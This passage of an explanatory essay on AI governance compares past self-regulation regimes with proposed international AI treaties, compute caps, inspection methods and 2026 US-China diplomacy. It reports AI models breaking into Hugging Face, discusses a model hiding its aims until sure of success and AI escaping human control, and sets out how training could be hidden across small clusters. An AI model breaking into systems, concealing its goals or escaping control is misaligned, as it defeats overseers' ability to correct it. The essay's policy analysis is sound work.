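### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

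| Case | Few companies? | Visible violations? | A substitute to sell? | A penalty for outsiders? | Shared damage from one accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No | Partly: public emissions data, but no limits | No | No | Yes |
| INPO | Yes | Yes, to inspectors | Not needed; reactors kept running | No outsiders among plant operators | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes, trade limits | Not from accidents; ozone loss threatened everyone |
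| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Partly, through inspections | Not needed; companies kept their ordinary products | Yes, trade limits | Partly, to the industry's reputation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Not needed | No | Little |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Mostly not | Only in part | Not yet | Partly |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the chemical treaty has worked fairly well although it covers thousands of plants. Still, the two least successful arrangements lacked both a clear test for violations and a penalty for outsiders. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, similarly concludes that effective programs need an outside power that can discipline members and an impartial check on whether they comply.

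Frontier AI has few companies, which helps. Six signed the White House Accord, fewer than belong to INPO. But the number of frontier companies could grow quickly, because the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind. INPO didn't face this problem, because a working reactor can't be shared over the internet.

A large data center is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from its walls and power lines whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. AI is closer to biology than to CFCs in this respect, because air samples can't reveal a secret training run. Embedded evaluators could make violations easier to detect if every company had them.

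CFC makers could sell a substitute because people who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas provided it. AI customers often want the same ability that makes a model dangerous, since a model that can replace a researcher might also improve itself. Companies can still sell weaker or more specialized models during a slowdown, and these will satisfy many customers. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their income from frontier models. Google could more easily give up some AI income because it earns most of its money from advertising.

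DuPont's history offers some hope on this point. Companies have little reason to spend heavily on safer kinds of AI while the dangerous kind is legal and sells better. If they expected a firm limit on the dangerous kind, research into safer kinds might become worth paying for.

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. An AI company that stays out of a safety agreement so far faces only some bad publicity. Governments could deny such companies chips or customers, but they haven't agreed to do so.

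**Shared damage.** After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic as well, and all the leading companies came under pressure to accept controls. To that extent, AI companies, like nuclear companies, are harmed by each other's accidents. But customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another within minutes, so a company may also gain business from a rival's accident. A law could strengthen the companies' shared interest in preventing accidents by requiring every frontier AI company to contribute when one of them causes more damage than it can pay for, as nuclear companies must.

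INPO had another advantage that isn't shown in these columns. Its members could all do well at once, because a safer reactor in Ohio took no customers from one in Georgia. AI companies, by contrast, are competing for a prize they expect to go mostly to the winner.

### What if there is no accident to learn from?

The comparison may fail for a more basic reason, which is that other industries learned from disasters they survived. Three Mile Island led to INPO, and Bhopal to Responsible Care. Between 1915 and 1963, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy took 54 days to set up a strict system of safety certification, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. An industry that risks human extinction can't rely on learning this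 way. It has to get safety right the first time, because nobody would be left to find the cause or certify the next model.

However, smaller accidents may come first, and they can change an industry without killing many people. The Three Mile Island meltdown killed nobody directly. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody either, but within a few months OpenAI had paused training twice and six companies had agreed to outside audits. Someone who expects AI to fail in many small ways before it fails in a large one can reasonably hope that companies and governments will learn in time.

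That hope is strongest if the small failures resemble the large one. Nuclear engineers know the steps by which a stuck valve can lead to a melted core, so the NRC can estimate how close each incident came to a meltdown and pay special attention to the worst. Nobody can make that estimate for AI. A system that hid its aims until it was sure of success would give no warning of the most important failure, even if many clumsier systems had been caught earlier.

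People also tend to learn too narrow a lesson from a disaster. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, Congress and the industry made tankers much safer. But they did too little about deepwater drilling, which caused the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. AI companies have responded to the break-ins of 2026 mainly by restricting internet access and watching their models more closely. These sensible measures may not help much against a model that causes harm through the people who trust it.

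INPO also needed several years to develop its inspections, and longer to get the authority to enforce them. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, the rate METR found, it would double 15 times in five years.

Governments don't always wait for a disaster before they act. They signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone could identify a person killed by ozone loss, and while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the ozone hole. They had a measurement that any country could repeat and a plausible theory of how much worse the loss would get. Tests of AI models could serve the same purpose if independent laboratories could repeat them and largely agreed on what the results meant. At present, AI companies control access to the most capable models, and test results are often ambiguous. DuPont disputed much clearer evidence about ozone for 13 years,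 so AI companies could dispute these results too.

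## Could a treaty between governments restrain AI companies?

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign it, and the United States cannot legally force inspections of their laboratories in China. A treaty could require the Chinese government to restrain them, even if they had promised nothing. It could also weaken the most common argument for racing, that a foreign rival will go ahead anyway.

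Governments need restraint for much the same reason as companies do. Even a government that regulated AI perfectly in its own country's interest would take too much risk with foreigners' lives. In the worked example, an early launch was worth $1 trillion to society, which justified an extinction risk of at most 0.0125%. Suppose the United States receives the whole gain and its government counts only the lives of its 340 million people. At $1 million per life, it would accept a risk of about 0.3%. That is far below the company's 5%, but about 24 times the maximum justified when everyone's lives are counted.

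### How would a treaty reach a company?

Several things have to happen before a treaty changes what a company does.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Every country with a frontier AI company joins | One stays out, or the US Senate withholds the two-thirds majority that a formal treaty needs |
| National law | Each country turns the treaty into rules for its companies | The legislature delays, or adds exceptions |
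| Licensing and inspection | A regulator decides who may train large models, and inspectors visit data centers | The regulator has too few experts, or the government hides a project of its own |
| Punishment | The regulator stops companies that cheat, and other countries punish a government that lets them | The government protects its leading company, or is too powerful to punish |

If each of the four steps had an independent 80% chance of working, all four would work only 41% of the time. In practice the chances are linked, because a government that badly wants the treaty to succeed will probably manage all four steps, while a reluctant one could weaken the treaty at any of them.

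National law can weaken the treaty it implements. When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The same exception in a law implementing an AI treaty could exempt the most dangerous projects from inspection, because governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

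If all four steps work, a license requirement restrains a company more than a fine does, because it stops even a company that would pay the fine and launch anyway.

### A treaty to stop the race

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. The researchers think nobody yet knows how to make a system safe if it is much smarter than people, so a regulator couldn't tell a company how to do it.

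The halt would have to be worldwide. By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

#### What would it forbid?

The proposal measures a training run in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

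- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit would stop companies from training new models on the scale of some that already exist, though they could keep running the existing ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10²⁴.

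Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need two years to reach the upper limit but could pass the lower limit in a week. Inspectors who watched only the larger sites would therefore miss some training that needs approval.

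Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips already in use, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also reject relying on owners to report their chips, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

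#### Why restrict research too?

As with a private agreement, better methods would erode the limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do what takes 16 today within about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of progress at once.

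The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers.

This part of the plan is outdated because it counts only human researchers. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. If a permitted model can do forbidden research, governments also have to know what its users ask it to do. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and warned that controls on the use of models would be more invasive than controls on training. They thought their design would be technically sufficient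 if governments adopted it in 2025, when they wrote it, but that later advances could undermine it.

#### What would happen to a country that broke the rules?

The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If any country, inside or outside the agreement, worked towards superintelligence, members would first respond with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which could include sabotage or military force.

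These threats are credible against a small country but much less so between the United States and China, since neither could attack the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. If either cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again, so the agreement depends on both preferring a joint halt to a race.

#### When would the halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can prevent misuse, and any further development happens in a cautious, globally monitored project. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough.

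AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at the research, while later ones may be too dangerous to trust. That is a strong reason not to rely on the plan, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and governments could agree to a treaty with fixed review dates without settling that question first.

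### Could a lighter treaty do enough?

The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* in 2024. Companies could carry on until government AI safety institutes decided that AI was too close to escaping human control. Each member country, including at least the United States and China, would then halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. After the halt, a company could still develop a general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

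The 0.002% figure is the level of risk that the proposal's supporters say society accepts from nuclear reactors. But no reactor accident could kill everyone. If losing control of AI meant extinction, a 0.002% risk would amount to 160,000 expected deaths a year. A risk that low would still be a great improvement on the 5% that the company in the worked example would accept, but only if someone could measure it, which nobody can do at present.

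Governments might find a conditional treaty easier to sign, because it would require little of them until the halt began. But it would also postpone the hardest argument, which is whether to begin the halt. If the treaty had been in force in July 2026, the institutes would have had to decide whether the break-in at Hugging Face meant that AI was too close to escaping control. Amodei believes every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to them, but admits that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. The institutes would be judging companies that their own governments want to succeed. Inspectors would also need years of preparation before the halt, because they couldn't find hundreds of thousands of unregistered chips in a week.

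*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a different compromise, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil first wrote for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Only a joint international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies below that cap but above a lower danger threshold would need a license from MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. They would have to prove their systems were safe, whereas under most company policies somebody has to find a danger first. MAGIC would also build an emergency system that could halt training or withdraw a model, and governments would rehearse using it.

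| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional treaty | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do limits begin? | In stages, as soon as governments agree | When safety institutes judge that AI is too close to escaping control | As soon as governments agree |
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No potentially unsafe training after the halt begins | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the joint laboratory |
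| Limits on research | Yes | None specified | The most advanced research happens only in the joint laboratory |
| Who decides? | A council led by the United States and China | National safety institutes | The joint laboratory and regulators it certifies |
| When may developers go further? | After years of proven safety research | When they show that the risk is very low | When the laboratory and world leaders have convincing evidence of safety |

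A joint laboratory would have no rival to beat, so it would have little reason to cut safety work. It would give smaller countries a reason to join by sharing the benefits with them. But nobody outside it could repeat its experiments on the largest models, so its mistakes might go unnoticed. Its scientists could also take home the knowledge needed to start a national project.

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti compared to the size of ChatGPT in 2023, has become looser since then. If methods have improved threefold a year, a training run of that size can now do what would have taken 27 times as much computing in 2023. A treaty that sets a cap on computing therefore needs a body that can lower it quickly, without every member having to ratify the change.

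### What could inspectors detect?

Large data centers would be the easiest for inspectors to find because they use enormous amounts of electricity and many specialized parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from suppliers of those parts to find undeclared sites. At declared sites, cameras could show whether anyone removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also compare data centers with their design plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. This might reveal a hidden room full of chips.

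Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A site's electricity use gives some clues, but other heavy computing in the same building can hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes that AI data centers run only AI work, and rates this as highly feasible within one to two years. The paper also proposes keeping these data centers off sensitive military sites, where a government would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Governments that want AI for their armies may resist that rule.

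Some computing, such as mining cryptocurrency, produces a result that anyone can check quickly without repeating the work. Inspectors have no equally simple way to check that a company has only been running an approved model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because, from the outside, a model practicing tasks during training looks a lot like one serving customers.

Small clusters are a more serious problem. Suppose a cheat spreads 1,024 chips over 64 sites, with only 16 at each. The chips would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. If they worked as efficiently as chips in one building, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. Slow long-distance connections would reduce that efficiency, but even at a tenth of it, the chips would need less than four months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that such decentralized training makes inspections less effective. Whistleblowers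 could still report it, and records of who owns each chip could show that one buyer controlled all 64 sites.

Sensors cannot detect a better algorithm, because a researcher can carry the idea in their head. Inspectors could look for its effects, which is why Scher and colleagues would allow medium-sized training runs only if they use approved methods. An unfamiliar technique in such a run would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

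Inspectors cannot control models that are already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A treaty could stop companies from publishing stronger models, but the longer governments delay it, the better the public model that a future violator can start from.

### What are the best arguments against a treaty?

**Cheating.** A country that secretly kept developing AI could gain a decisive lead over those that had stopped. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a government can hide a large violation for years. No detection system is perfect, but several imperfect methods can work well together. If a hidden project needs a year and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it has a 28% chance of going undetected. If an independent method, such as a whistleblower program, also has a 10% chance of finding it each month, that falls to 8%.

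That reply depends on how quickly a cheat can succeed. If the project needs only three months, it escapes both methods 53% of the time. A country could also cheat openly, by leaving the treaty and using the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They kept the chips so that people could go on using current AI, which makes the treaty easier to sign but riskier.

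**Concentration of power.** Governments would register chips, monitor training and track researchers, and some governments would abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the AI race would concentrate power more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries.

Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is not, as the sceptics believe, the public would live under the surveillance without getting the benefit. A council that starts with only two governments also concentrates power, and most of the world's people live in neither country.

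**Lost benefits.** As calculated earlier, if we count only people now alive, going a year without AI that could halve the death rate is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A 20-year halt would therefore have to cut the risk by about 10 points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk at around 10%, so the halt would roughly break even if it eliminated the risk.

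This objection is strong against a halt of decades but weaker against a halt of two or three years. The proposed treaties would allow AI for specific tasks such as finding medicines, so patients would lose only the benefits that require more capable general models. The case for waiting would also be stronger if AI advanced medicine slowly or if people gave weight to future generations.

**Advantage to authoritarian states.** Journalists and courts would scrutinize American companies, whose employees can talk to both, while a Chinese laboratory could hide more easily. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), published on December 7, reports that he supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

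Such a freeze is close to what Scher and colleagues propose, so a treaty would meet this objection if the checks worked equally well in both countries. The checks would therefore have to rely more on cameras, chip records and physical access than on whistleblowers, who take much greater risks in China. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would still give up some of its lead, so it would have to decide whether the lead was worth more than the reduction in risk.

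Export controls complicate the bargain. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to chips. The restrictions slow Chinese companies down and limit the number of chips that inspectors must find. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors couldn't count by checking the sales records of Nvidia and its suppliers.

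### Where does diplomacy stand?

No government has agreed to anything close to these proposals. The United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents, and to keep people involved in military decisions.

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump ruled out further moves toward AI guardrails with China. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China agreed. Xi, however, publicly urged safeguards and said that AI must develop under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). He didn't commit China to anything specific, but his statements make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders don't recognize the danger.

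The US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the term used for the technology. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

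A hotline could be very useful if an AI system escaped and began attacking computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise blame the other. But it wouldn't make an escape less likely. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither country had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its models were.

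In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could matter because a future treaty would need tests that both governments trusted. Their dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

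Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it wouldn't restrain a company training a dangerous model for civilian customers, and neither government has explained how the other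 could check compliance.

The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

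#### What about Europe and the United Nations?

The European Union has mostly relied on its own AI Act, which applies to any company that sells in its market. In 2024, the EU, Britain and the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets governments exempt national security work and sets no limit on AI training.

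The United Nations has created forums to discuss AI but no body that can restrain it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can summarize evidence but can't tell governments what to do. A month later, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China has been more supportive of international institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. But supporting an organization it would host is much easier for China than letting American inspectors into its data centers.

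Scher and colleagues expected such slow progress, and their staged plan begins with building trust and sharing information. The hotline and the exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could take a useful next step without limiting any company by agreeing on which incidents each country must report and letting experts from both run the same tests on the same models.
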